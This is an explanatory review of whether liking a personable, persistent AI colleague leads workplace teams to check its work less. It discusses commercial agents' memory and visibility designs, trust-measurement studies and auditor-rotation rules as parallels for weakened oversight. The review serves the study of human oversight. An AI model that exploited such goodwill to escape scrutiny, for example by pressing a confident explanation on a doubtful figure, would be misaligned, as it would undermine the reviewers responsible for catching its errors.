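# Affective trust in personable, persistent AI colleagues and its effect on human oversight

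## What affective trust is and where it could weaken oversight

A persistent AI colleague is an AI agent that stays with a team for weeks or months, keeps some memory of earlier work, and has a persona, meaning a name, manner and character that stay the same between sessions. "Agent" here means an AI system that carries out tasks with several steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, with little human direction. People who work with such an agent every day may come to like it. Affective trust is the willingness to depend on someone because of liking, a bond, or a sense that the other party cares. If affective trust leads people to check the agent's work less, or keeps them from reporting its mistakes, a pleasant manner can weaken human oversight without any change in the quality of the work.

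Until recently, most workplace AI served one person at a time and did nothing between requests. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards agents that a whole team shares and that start work unprompted. It names Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as commercial examples, and reports on a study of a similar agent with a friendly persona in more than twenty teams at Google. Researchers still dispute what separates a teammate from a tool. Hughes and Habli, whose review of 53 experiments Qadri and colleagues cite, distinguish them by the length of the relationship, since real teams last for more than one interaction. Yet nearly half of the "teammate" research they reviewed tested something closer to an assistant, with one person giving orders to one machine.

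### Three products and what they remember

Claude Tag puts Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into the workplace chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so one person can pick up a task where another left off. If administrators allow "ambient" behaviour, Claude also posts updates unasked and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Its memory consists of short notes, such as a team decision or a preferred report format. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that these notes belong to the channel, not to any individual, and that anyone in the channel can read or correct them. Notes from public channels are available across the workspace, while private channels keep their own.

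According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag*, customers cannot change Claude's name, handle or avatar. But the model behind them can change, and the footer of each reply shows which model answered. A team could therefore spend months building confidence in "Claude" and then find itself working with a different model, with different weaknesses, under the same name and picture.

Slack (2026) markets Slackbot as a "trusted, always-on colleague" that draws on the messages and files its user can already see and keeps the conversation private to that user. Slackbot stores preferences, such as a concise writing style, and topics, such as a current project. It looks for new material weekly, and users can edit the entries or turn off the collection. By June 2026, Slackbot could also act on a schedule or when a message was posted in a channel (Slack, *The AI that knows your work and organization*,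 2026). Slack writes the product page in a chatty first person ("I'm your personalized AI, right where you work").

Grok Bot goes furthest in giving the agent a character. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), from SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, presents "Bots" that users message like colleagues and that work around the clock on a cloud computer. Each Bot has a name, a job title, an avatar with expressive eyes and its own memory of past conversations. The coding-software company Cursor offers Grok Bot to its subscribers, and its documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, describes that memory as stable preferences, important facts and summaries of earlier work. A user can keep dozens of Bots, and some users make one a "chief of staff" over the others.

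These arrangements differ in how likely colleagues are to catch a mistake. Claude Tag posts its channel work in a thread that the whole channel can see. In a private Slackbot conversation, probably only the user will see an error, and the user is also the person with the most reason to be fond of the agent.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. They define trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the agent produces. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A heavy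 workload, time pressure or an operator's confidence in their own skill can all change reliance while trust stays the same. A questionnaire in which people report warm feelings towards an agent is therefore weak evidence about how they oversee it.

People can also trust for different reasons. Competence-based trust is willingness to depend on someone because of evidence of skill and reliability. A reviewer has this kind of trust if they approve an agent's weekly report with little checking because the last forty were correct. If they do so because the agent is good company and always asks how the product launch went, their trust is affective. The organisational psychologist Daniel McAllister measured the two separately among managers in the 1990s, and many later papers call them "cognition-based" and "affect-based" trust.

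Lee and See quote an older and similar distinction from the sociologist Bernard Barber, between expecting competent performance and expecting someone to put others' interests above their own. The match is loose because an expectation of goodwill is a belief, which can be true or false, whereas liking is a feeling. Lee and See treat feeling as one of three processes that produce trust, alongside analysis and analogy, rather than dividing trust into two kinds. They regard any attitude as partly emotional, so on their account no trust rests purely on evidence. The practical question is therefore how much of a person's trust in an agent would remain if the agent did the same work in a flat, impersonal voice.

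Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capabilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With AI agents, overreliance means accepting a wrong output.

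Calibration can also be assessed in more detail. Trust has good "resolution" when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and high "functional specificity" when a person trusts each function of a system according to how well that function works. An agent that summarises threads well but reconciles invoices badly should be trusted only with the summaries. Affective trust seems likely to have low functional specificity, because people like or dislike a persona as a whole.

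People delegate partly so that they can check less, so some reduction in checking doesn't make trust a defect. Lee and See point out that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it is for anyone who hands an agent eight hours of work.

### The four links of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. For an agent in a team, oversight can usefully be split into four steps: checking, noticing, reporting and acting. An error is corrected only if all four happen.

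Checking means opening the agent's output or the record of how the agent produced it. Product design directly affects this step. Claude Tag ends each delivery with a link to the full session record, which anyone in the channel can open, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) reports that making the Bot's computer screen more prominent encouraged users to supervise it more. The designers chose instead to keep the screen in the background, where users can open it as a side panel or take it over. Users had told them that they wanted reassurance that the Bot was still working and that it was on the right track. The avatar's movement shows only that the Bot is working, so a user who wants to know whether the work is going well has to hover over the avatar or open the panel. SpaceXAI gives no figures on whether people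 catch fewer errors with this design.

Noticing means recognising an error in something one has opened. It takes skill and attention, and a reader who likes the author may read more charitably. Reporting means telling someone who can do something about the error, such as a manager, the team, the maker or the agent itself. People are often reluctant to point out a friend's mistake in front of colleagues, and a named agent with a friendly manner might provoke some of the same reluctance. But people might also find it easier to raise a mistake with an agent that takes correction cheerfully. Acting means correcting the output, stopping the agent or withdrawing its permissions. It can come too late, and Cursor warns that stopping a Bot does not undo what it has already done.

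An invented example shows how the links combine. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, spread evenly over its outputs. In an ordinary team, a reviewer checks 60% of the outputs, notices 70% of the errors in them, reports 80% of those and acts on 90% of the reports. In a team that is fond of the agent, the reviewer checks 50% of the outputs and reports 70% of the errors noticed, while the other rates stay the same.

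| Link | Ordinary team: rate | Errors that get through this link | Fond team: rate | Errors that get through this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 60% | 60 | 50% | 50 |
| Noticing | 70% | 42 | 70% | 35 |
| Reporting | 80% | 33.6 | 70% | 24.5 |
| Acting | 90% | 30.2 | 90% | 22.1 |

The ordinary team corrects about 30 errors and the fond team about 22. A manager would probably not notice either of the two drops of ten percentage points, but together they remove more than a quarter of the corrections. To make up the loss only by reading more carefully, the reviewer would have to notice 96% of the errors in the outputs they open. A study that measures only one link can therefore miss most of the loss, or find a loss that another link offsets.

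The number of errors the agent makes matters as much as the rates. The ordinary team leaves about 70 errors uncorrected and the fond team about 78. If the fond team's agent made 90 errors instead of 100, that team would also leave about 70, despite its weaker oversight. The example also overstates how many corrections are lost when a reviewer skips only the safest outputs.

### What would show an affective effect

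An experiment on affective trust has to hold the agent's competence fixed, so every group of reviewers should see the same outputs with the same errors. The groups should differ in the agent's warmth (cues of friendliness and goodwill, such as praise, emojis and expressions of care) or in the rapport they have built with it over time. The researchers then have to measure oversight: which records people open, which planted errors they find, and what they report and correct. Finally, they have to show that any difference between the groups comes from affective trust.

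The hardest part is showing that affective trust caused a difference in checking. Random assignment can show that an agent's warm manner reduced checking but not why, because researchers can't assign people a feeling. Warm wording may also make an agent seem more capable, in which case reviewers check less mainly because they misjudge its competence, and affection plays little part. Researchers therefore need to measure both affective trust and trust in the agent's competence, and see which one changes along with checking. They also need longer studies, because a twenty-minute session can vary the number of emojis an agent uses but can hardly produce the bond that forms over months of shared work. The available studies each meet some of these conditions.

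Three other things can cause the same drop in oversight. One is that checking is tedious, so people do less of it to save effort. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. They add that long use of automation can erode the skills people need to spot mistakes. All of this would happen with an impersonal tool too. It also gets worse over time, as a bond grows, so a team checking less in its sixth month than in its first is little evidence that affection is the cause. A fair comparison needs an impersonal agent that people have used for just as long.

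A reviewer may also check less because responsibility for mistakes seems to have shifted to somebody else. In a channel, Claude Tag acts under its own accounts and its name appears on the work, whereas Anthropic attributes the same work to the user if it was done in a direct message. Each member of a shared channel can also assume that another has opened the record. If shifted responsibility is the cause, calling an agent an "employee" should reduce checking even when the agent is curt and unlikeable.

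The remaining alternative to affective trust is competence-based trust, which is earned by good work and, when calibrated, ought to reduce checking. Cursor tells Grok Bot users that "Routines earn trust the same way people do," and advises them to automate preparation first and to keep requiring approval for sending, purchasing and deleting. Competence-based trust should fall after a run of errors and differ from task to task. Trust that survives the errors, or spreads to tasks on which the agent has no record, is more likely to be affective.

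Everyday accounts mix these together. In SpaceXAI's launch announcement, one employee compares using Grok Bot to "chatting with a friend". A salesman says he trusts a workflow "to run forever" and values the time he saves by not reviewing it. Emma, an operations worker, used to check on her Bots every fifteen minutes but stopped as they got better. SpaceXAI selected these testimonials, and even if they are accurate, they don't show why the employees checked less. Testing whether liking played any part would require giving Emma a Bot with the same record but no personality and seeing whether she stopped checking it just as soon.

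## Measuring the two kinds of trust, from managers to AI teammates

Researchers need separate measures of the two kinds of trust to find out whether a worker like Emma stops checking an agent because she likes it or because it does good work. One of the most widely used sets of measures comes from *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), in which managers reported how far, and in what way, they trusted particular human colleagues.

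### McAllister's managers and their peers

McAllister recruited participants through the executive MBA programme of a university in southern California. Each participating student or graduate named two peers from other departments, one they worked well with and one they worked less well with. All three filled in questionnaires about one another, and someone who knew their work, usually a superior, rated their performance. This produced 175 manager-peer pairs from 194 people, almost three-quarters of them highly educated men.

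The trust questionnaire has eleven statements, which the manager rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six measure competence-based trust, covering the peer's professionalism, track record and reputation, and whether the manager can count on the peer not to cause extra work through carelessness. The other five measure affective trust, including whether the manager can talk freely to the peer about difficulties at work and whether both would "feel a sense of loss" if a transfer ended their work together. About half the managers agreed, at least to some extent, that they would feel such a loss and that both sides had invested emotionally in the relationship. Affective trust between colleagues is therefore common, although managers' average score was higher for competence-based trust (5.4) than for affective trust (4.7).

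In McAllister's model, competence-based trust comes first. People need to know that a colleague is dependable before they accept kindness as sincere, because favours from somebody with no track record can look like an attempt to win influence. Consistent with this, competence-based trust was the strongest predictor of affective trust, at 0.63, followed by friendly support from the peer at 0.24 and frequency of contact at 0.22. Each figure holds the other factors constant, and 0 would mean no relationship. Friendly support included listening to the manager's worries and taking a personal interest. Purely practical help, such as sharing a heavy workload, did not predict affective trust. If the same holds for software, an agent that is available all day and asks people how they are doing already offers frequent contact and friendly support, and needs only a decent record to gain competence-based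 trust as well.

McAllister also argued that affective trust can outlast the evidence it was based on. Once people decide that a colleague cares about them, they take the colleague's good motives for granted and explain away lapses. The psychologist Robert Zajonc had made the general point in 1980: "Affect often persists after a complete invalidation of its original cognitive basis." If that happens with a friendly AI agent, its reviewers will forgive errors that ought to make them check more. But McAllister took this idea from earlier psychology and did not test it. Each person answered the questionnaire only once, so the study could not track what happened to trust after a mistake.

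McAllister predicted that managers who trusted a peer's competence would monitor that peer less and take fewer defensive measures, such as keeping a backup plan or working around the peer. He made no such prediction for affective trust. The study could not test these predictions because the managers' answers about monitoring and defensive behaviour matched their answers about competence-based trust so closely that McAllister could not show statistically that they measured different things. He left the monitoring scale out of the analysis, and so could not test two further predictions, that monitoring and defensive behaviour would hurt a manager's own performance.

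The questionnaire's trust and monitoring items overlap. One of the six items on competence-based trust is about whether people would monitor the peer more closely if they knew more about him or her, and one of the monitoring items is that the peer does not need close monitoring. A manager who answers one has more or less answered the other. The study that introduced the field's questionnaire therefore contains no finding on whether either kind of trust reduces checking, though later research on self-managing teams examined that question. For studies of AI agents, it is better to record what reviewers open and correct than to ask them how much they check, because their answers may only measure their trust a second time.

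McAllister found that managers with more affective trust in a colleague reported more need-based monitoring, meaning that they kept an eye on whether the colleague was struggling (a coefficient of 0.36). This is some evidence against the worry that fondness makes people inattentive, but it is weak because the scale has only two items, both about whether managers can tell how the peer is doing. Nobody checked whether the managers were right, or whether a manager who notices a friend struggling corrects the friend's work or makes allowances for it.

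Contrary to several other hypotheses, competence-based trust was unrelated to the peer's reliability in the job, to professional credentials, and to whether the two people shared an ethnic background. The result for reliability more likely reflects how reliability was measured than a weak link between competence and competence-based trust. The peers rated their own reliability, and their average of 6.2 out of 7 left little variation to detect. Superiors' ratings of the peers' performance did correlate with the managers' competence-based trust, at 0.40.

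The predictions about performance also had little support. Need-based monitoring was not associated with higher ratings for the manager, and it was associated with lower ratings for the peer, perhaps because weak performers attract concern. Managers who gave friendly support got higher ratings, as McAllister had predicted, but those who gave practical help got lower ones. Friendly support also seemed to be associated with better performance by the peer, but this association disappeared when McAllister added trust as a direct predictor of performance.

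### Whether liking makes people rely on a colleague

A survey can show which attitudes go together but not which causes which. In *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which they tried to change each kind of trust. They then measured participants' willingness to rely on a colleague, for example by letting him give a presentation in their place, and to disclose something sensitive, such as trouble at home that was affecting their work.

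In the first two experiments, students read about an invented colleague. In one, a junior consultant called Peter either had an A average and tended to finish work well and on time, or had a C average and tended to hand in poor work late. Separately, students read either that they liked Peter and that he really listened, or the opposite. The third experiment asked full-time workers in North America to describe a real colleague who fitted one of the four combinations, and then to imagine sharing a demanding project with that person.

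The revealing cases are those in which the two kinds of trust conflict. The table gives average willingness in those groups.

| Experiment | Rely: competent, not liked | Rely: liked, not competent | Disclose: competent, not liked | Disclose: liked, not competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: invented colleague, 224 students (scale 1–9) | 5.56 | 5.30 | 4.12 | 5.80 |
| 2: invented colleague, 238 students (scale 1–5) | 3.37 | 3.38 | 2.88 | 3.46 |
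| 3: real colleague, 354 workers (scale 1–5) | 3.64 | 2.70 | 2.13 | 3.47 |

People confided in the colleague they liked, regardless of competence. When asked about relying on an invented colleague, students were as willing to depend on a likeable but careless person as on a capable person they disliked, but when the colleague was real, willingness to depend on the capable one was higher by nearly a full point on a five-point scale. Gill and colleagues suggest that remembering an actual person makes the consequences of careless work more vivid. They nevertheless conclude that affective trust is "more consequential" than competence-based trust, which is hard to reconcile with their third experiment. That experiment deserves the most weight on reliance because its participants knew what it was like to work with the person.

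Liking also raised ratings in the third experiment. Workers gave an average rating of 2.23 to real colleagues who were neither liked nor competent. Liking alone raised this by about half a point and competence alone by 1.4 points, so the effect of liking was roughly a third as large. Among competent colleagues, liking added about one point (4.62 against 3.64). Gill and colleagues had not predicted this larger effect and advise caution about it. It could matter for AI agents, because a commercially successful agent will probably be competent most of the time. These experiments cannot show whether the extra reliance would include overreliance, since participants had no work to check.

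Researchers at Aalto University who conducted interviews call low competence-based trust combined with high emotional trust "blind trust". Oversight should be most fragile here, because the person has little evidence that the work is good but feels comfortable depending on it anyway. With real human colleagues, however, this combination did not produce much reliance, and the average of 2.70 was on the unwilling side of the scale's midpoint. Interviews can show that some people feel this way about an AI system, but not how many do or how much less they check its work.

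In all three experiments, the attempt to change affective trust also changed competence-based trust. Students who read that they liked Peter rated him as more competent than students who read that they didn't, although both groups read the same facts about his grades and punctuality. Liking may therefore not account for all of the extra reliance.

### Imagining an AI teammate

This carries over to AI agents only if people form affective trust towards software. Georganta and Ulfert (2024) tested this in *My colleague is an AI!* with 127 people, most of them students. The participants imagined being the marketing expert in a five-person team organising an author's book launch and tour. They read profiles of their four human colleagues and learned that the project was going well. Then the team's data analyst moved to another project. The replacement was an "AI agent" for 59 participants and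 a person for the other 68, with the same skills listed in both profiles.

On a five-point scale, participants rated competence-based trust almost identically for the AI (4.24) and the human (4.28), but affective trust was lower for the AI (3.58 against 4.02). They also judged the AI less trustworthy overall. Georganta and Ulfert had expected the AI to score lower on every measure. They suggest that participants judged competence from the profile, which was the same for both, but felt less of a bond with the AI because it seemed foreign.

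They found no difference in trust behaviour either, but this result is weak evidence about reliance. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, one of which was dividing up the tasks for the tour. Leaving it to a supervisor counted as low trust and deciding together as high trust. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most people chose low-trust options whoever the new colleague was. The scores were also almost unrelated to either kind of trust. These choices are very different from a reviewer's decision to accept an analyst's figures without looking at them, which the study did not measure.

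The AI's affective score of 3.58 is above the midpoint, which is surprisingly high for an imaginary agent with no persona that participants had met only through a short profile. Perhaps people extend some goodwill to any new colleague. But the published sample items use the plural "my team members", so some participants may also have been thinking of the four humans.

*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) reports a different pattern from two larger experiments, which compared human–AI teams with all-human teams, using 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. In the teams of two, people saw an AI partner as less trustworthy than a human one, and trusted it less for that reason. In an exploratory analysis, competence-based trust, the kind that had not differed among the 127, was lower towards the AI. In the teams of three, the researchers found no difference between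 human–AI and all-human teams in how trust in individual members contributed to trust in the team. In both, people had more trust in members who seemed trustworthy and similar to themselves.

The two papers give no consistent answer on which kind of trust is lower for AI teammates, but they suggest that the shortfall is modest and depends on the setting. The journals received both manuscripts before today's persistent agents existed, one in July 2023 and the other in June 2021. Georganta and Ulfert attribute the lower trust partly to people's inexperience with AI teammates, so the gap may well be smaller among people who now work with them.

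### A questionnaire made for AI

McAllister's items suit two people who can miss each other. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) built a scale for AI from pairs of opposite adjectives. Respondents mark a point between the two adjectives in each pair, such as "incompetent" and "competent" or "ignoring" and "caring". The researchers took 33 pairs from earlier trust questionnaires and had 151 people use them to rate agents in short written scenarios. They then looked for groups of pairs whose ratings rose and fell together and removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to one group, which left 18 pairs for competence-based trust and 9 for affective trust.

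The two groups of adjectives were distinguishable but strongly correlated (0.78). The pairs that had to be removed included "insincere–sincere", "malicious–benevolent" and "unpleasant–likable". Removing them makes the scale statistically cleaner, but it also loses "unpleasant–likable", the item closest to plain liking. The remaining affective pairs, such as "rude–cordial" and "apathetic–empathetic", describe how the agent comes across, and a person can find an agent thoroughly cordial without feeling attached to it. The scale is therefore better at detecting whether a person perceives warmth than whether they have formed a bond.

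Shang and colleagues then tried to change the two kinds of trust using dialogues written by ChatGPT. In a preliminary study, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a lonely user, one designed to inspire affective trust and the other to lack it. The warmer replies raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, but they also raised competence-based trust by 0.80 points. Gill and colleagues found the same spillover. It may be partly legitimate, since empathy is a large part of being good at comforting someone.

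The main experiment had four groups and 168 usable responses. Each participant read two conversations, one about a faulty Wi-Fi connection and one about a conflict with another person. The AI's replies were high or low in cues of competence and, separately, high or low in cues of care. Each change shifted ratings on the scale it was meant to affect. Participants also answered one question about their general trust in the AI. Adding care made a substantial difference to general trust when the AI seemed less competent, but little difference when it seemed competent.

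If that holds at work, a friendly manner raises trust most in the agents that least deserve it. In the third experiment by Gill and colleagues, however, liking increased reliance on competent colleagues more than on incompetent ones. The two studies differ greatly. In one, participants gave a chatbot a general rating after two short conversations, while in the other they answered questions about specific risks with a person they knew.

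How much affective trust matters also seems to depend on the task. Across the scenarios Shang and colleagues used to build the scale, including medical diagnosis, self-driving taxis and tutoring, competence-based trust predicted general trust much more strongly than affective trust did (0.88 against 0.25). In the study about loneliness, the two were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.49). An agent that reconciles invoices is more like a self-driving taxi than a confidant, unless its users also start talking to it about their lives.

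### When the machine gets answers wrong

In all the studies above whose procedures are described, participants read about competence or remembered it. In *Trust Interplay*, a short 2025 conference report by Manor, Parush and Erel, participants watched a robot succeed or fail. Thirty students each solved twelve visual puzzles beside a simple robot shaped like a desk lamp. The robot scanned the screen and answered by pressing one of four buttons, and the screen then showed whether the student and the robot were each right. The robot got every puzzle right for ten students and eight of the twelve wrong for another ten. For the remaining ten, it looked at the puzzles but gave no answers.

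Competence-based trust was higher for the robot that was always right than for the one that was mostly wrong. Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the inaccurate robot. Affective trust did not differ between the groups. Only one of the thirty students would have trusted the robot to be there for them when they needed support.

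After a friendly agent makes a run of mistakes, its reviewers' competence-based trust should fall, as it did with the robot. But if affective trust does not respond to performance, it will stay where it was, and so will any reliance that depends on it. Earlier studies that Manor and colleagues cite, including one of their own with the same robot, found that attentive behaviour raised both kinds of trust. A persona could therefore raise confidence in an agent's competence at the start, while later errors would lower only the competence-based trust.

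The experiment does not show this, because there was hardly any affective trust to lose. Manor and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the robot's attentive gestures had raised affective trust in their earlier study. That is a good reply on whether competence can create a bond, since scores had room to rise and accuracy didn't raise them. It does not address whether errors can damage an existing bond. To test that, the robot would have to gain people's affective trust first and then start getting the puzzles wrong. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

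Another experiment suggests that performance can sometimes matter for affective trust. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* tested drivers' reactions to an in-car assistant, using items very like McAllister's. Drivers' sense of emotional investment in the relationship depended on the combination of their mood and the agent's reliability, with happy drivers who had a reliable agent giving higher ratings. This was only one item among several, so it does not overturn the robot result, but it is a reason not to assume that affective trust is unaffected by errors.

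### Problems with the measures

The in-car study also shows a weakness in the questionnaire, which is that answers can vary with mood. Angry drivers gave an average rating of 1.29 to the statement that they would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer use the agent, while happy drivers gave it 2.47. An answer that varies this much with mood is a poor measure of a lasting bond. In a workplace, a team could report more affective trust in its agent after a good quarter than after a bad one, even if neither the agent nor the team's everyday feelings about it had changed.

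Some of the items make little sense when the colleague is a machine. McAllister's statement about loss is true only if both parties would feel it, so a person who is very attached to an agent but thinks software feels nothing ought to disagree with it. Low affective scores for robots and AI teammates may therefore partly reflect people's beliefs about machines, and researchers would then underestimate attachment. The adjective scale avoids this problem, but it covers the agent's manner instead of the relationship.

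Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection, which applies to trust in people as much as in machines. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualisation, Operationalisation, and Empirical Literature*, they conclude that researchers should stop using McAllister's definitions and scales of affective trust, because these do not adequately separate its emotional basis from its rational one. Gill and colleagues reply that the two kinds of trust must be distinct because they have different consequences. Their own data support this for disclosure, which depended mostly on affective trust in all three experiments. The support is weaker for reliance, the outcome that matters for oversight, because both kinds of trust increased it in every experiment.

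The two kinds of trust are also harder to separate outside the laboratory. Gill and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 and 0.37 between them when the colleague was fictional, and 0.60 when participants described a real one. People tend to like colleagues who do good work, and liking a colleague tends to make them think better of that colleague's work. A company that surveyed its staff about a popular agent would probably find high levels of both kinds of trust, and could not tell from the survey which one was keeping people from checking the agent's logs.

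The biggest difference between these studies and working with a persistent agent is how long people had to develop trust. McAllister's pairs had real working relationships, and those who dealt with each other more often had more affective trust. Georganta and Ulfert's 127 participants never communicated with their AI analyst. Participants in the main experiment by Shang and colleagues read two conversations that appeared to be someone else's, and the students in the robot study had only twelve puzzles to become attached to a robotic lamp.

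## When trust between people reduces checking: self-managing teams and auditors

Human colleagues have years to become attached to one another, so researchers can study how established relationships affect checking. Self-managing teams and auditors are especially useful examples. The team members have no boss reviewing their work, so they have to check each other's. Auditors check a company's accounts, often dealing with the same finance staff year after year.

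### Trust and monitoring in self-managing teams

McAllister could not test whether trust reduces monitoring. The organisational researcher Claus Langfred tested this in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), a study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. Members of such a team decide how to divide and coordinate their work. Langfred expected members of trusting teams to be reluctant to monitor one another, because checking a colleague's work can look like an accusation and seems a waste of effort if the colleague is trustworthy.

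The study used questionnaires to measure how much team members trusted each other, how much they monitored each other's work, and how much individual autonomy they had, meaning freedom to decide how to do their own part of the job. Langfred combined the answers into scores for each team and compared these with the team's performance.

Teams with more trust did less monitoring. They performed better than less trusting teams when members had little individual autonomy, but worse when members had a lot. A plausible explanation is that people who work closely together see most of each other's work anyway, so they lose little by not checking it on purpose. If each member works alone and in their own way, a mistake may stay hidden until somebody looks for it.

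An AI agent that works overnight on a cloud computer has extremely high autonomy, while one that drafts a document as its user watches has very little. Langfred's results suggest that the same amount of trust could do harm with the first agent but not with the second. A company could therefore protect itself by making the agent's work more visible, for example by keeping that work in a shared channel, without trying to change how its staff feel about the agent.

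The study is limited evidence about affective trust because Langfred measured trust in the team as a whole, so the results can't show whether members stopped checking because they liked each other or because they respected each other's abilities. Langfred also didn't assign teams to high or low trust, so the association could arise because frequent monitoring damages trust. Team performance is also an imperfect measure of checking, since it depends on much more than how many errors members catch.

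### The familiarity threat

Auditors' professional rules assume that long acquaintance weakens scrutiny. Professional bodies in many countries adopt the ethics code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of the British-based accountancy body ACCA, reproduces the IESBA code in full. One of the five dangers the code lists is the "familiarity threat", the risk that an accountant with a long or close relationship with a client will become "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work".

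This definition covers two problems that can occur separately. One auditor may sympathise with a finance director and still check the figures line by line, while another may accept the figures out of habit without caring about the director. The code also recognises that an auditor can become too familiar with the financial statements, as well as with the people who prepare them. Someone who has read a company's accounts in the same format for six years may stop noticing what is odd about them. The same could happen to someone who reads an agent's weekly report, whether or not the agent has a personality.

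To judge how serious the threat is, a firm has to consider how long the individual has known the client, how personally close the individual is to senior managers, and how often they deal with each other. It also considers whether anyone more senior reviews the individual's work. The threat falls if the manager the auditor was close to leaves the company.

When the threat is serious, the code's main remedy is rotation, which means taking the person off the audit for several years. Rotation is compulsory for audits of "public interest entities", such as listed companies and banks. A key audit partner, one of the senior people responsible for the audit, may serve for no more than seven years in total before a "cooling-off" period. This period lasts five years for the engagement partner, who leads the audit. During that time, the partner may not advise the audit team on the client's affairs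 or deal frequently with the client's senior managers.

IESBA made the rule stricter because the earlier version let a partner return to a client after only two years. When it consulted on the change, IESBA acknowledged that a key audit partner could serve the same client for 14 years out of 16. The January 2017 revision kept the seven-year limit but lengthened the engagement partner's cooling-off period from two years to five, according to IESBA's *Stakeholder Questionnaire*.

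In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, limits partners to five years leading or reviewing a company's audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set the detailed requirements in 2003 and exempted some small firms. The lead partner and the "concurring" partner, who gives a second opinion on the audit, must then stay away for five years (SEC staff answers, reproduced in PwC, 2003). Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two.

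American law does not require a company to change its audit firm. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes this to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. In the European Union, Article 17 of Regulation 537/2014 limits a firm to ten years with the same public interest entity, followed by four years away (Better Regulation, *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, 2016). Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly, as FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) reported. Individual partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three, according to Accountancy Europe (2022). CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, says these limits are meant to address the familiarity threat and reinforce independence.

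| Rules | Who must rotate | Maximum service | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| International code | Engagement partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| International code | Partner who reviews the audit's quality | 7 years | 3 years |
| International code | Other key audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| United States | Lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States | Other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
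| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | Audit firm | 10 years, with possible extensions | 4 years |

The American limits may eventually change. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described plans to update the agency's guidance on auditor independence and denied that the aim was to weaken the standards (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). The SEC may also revisit the rules themselves, but a proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*.

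### Auditors who identify with their clients

Rules reflect regulators' fears, which could be mistaken. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 252 practising auditors. The survey measured how far each auditor identified with a client. People identify with an organisation when they feel that they belong to it and that its successes and failures are partly their own. This is related to affective trust but not quite the same, because people can feel they belong to an organisation without believing that it cares about them.

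Auditors identified with their clients, and those who identified more strongly were more likely to go along with the client's preferred accounting treatment. This concerns the last step of oversight, acting on what was found, because an auditor who gives way in a disagreement has already examined the accounts and noticed something debatable. A reviewer who is fond of an AI agent might similarly spot a doubtful figure, read the agent's confident explanation and let the figure stand.

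Later surveys in Sweden had similar results. Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors at firms outside the "Big Four", the largest international accounting firms. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its position and to do other things that reduce audit quality. The problem therefore affects ordinary checking as well as open disagreements. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners considered a hypothetical negotiation with their largest client, and those who identified more with the client were more willing to concede or compromise.

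All three studies rely on auditors' own answers at one point in time. An auditor who tends to avoid conflict might feel close to clients and also give way to them, without the closeness being the cause. The client also pays the audit firm, and losing a large client can damage a partner's career, so an auditor has reasons to be agreeable that are unrelated to affection.

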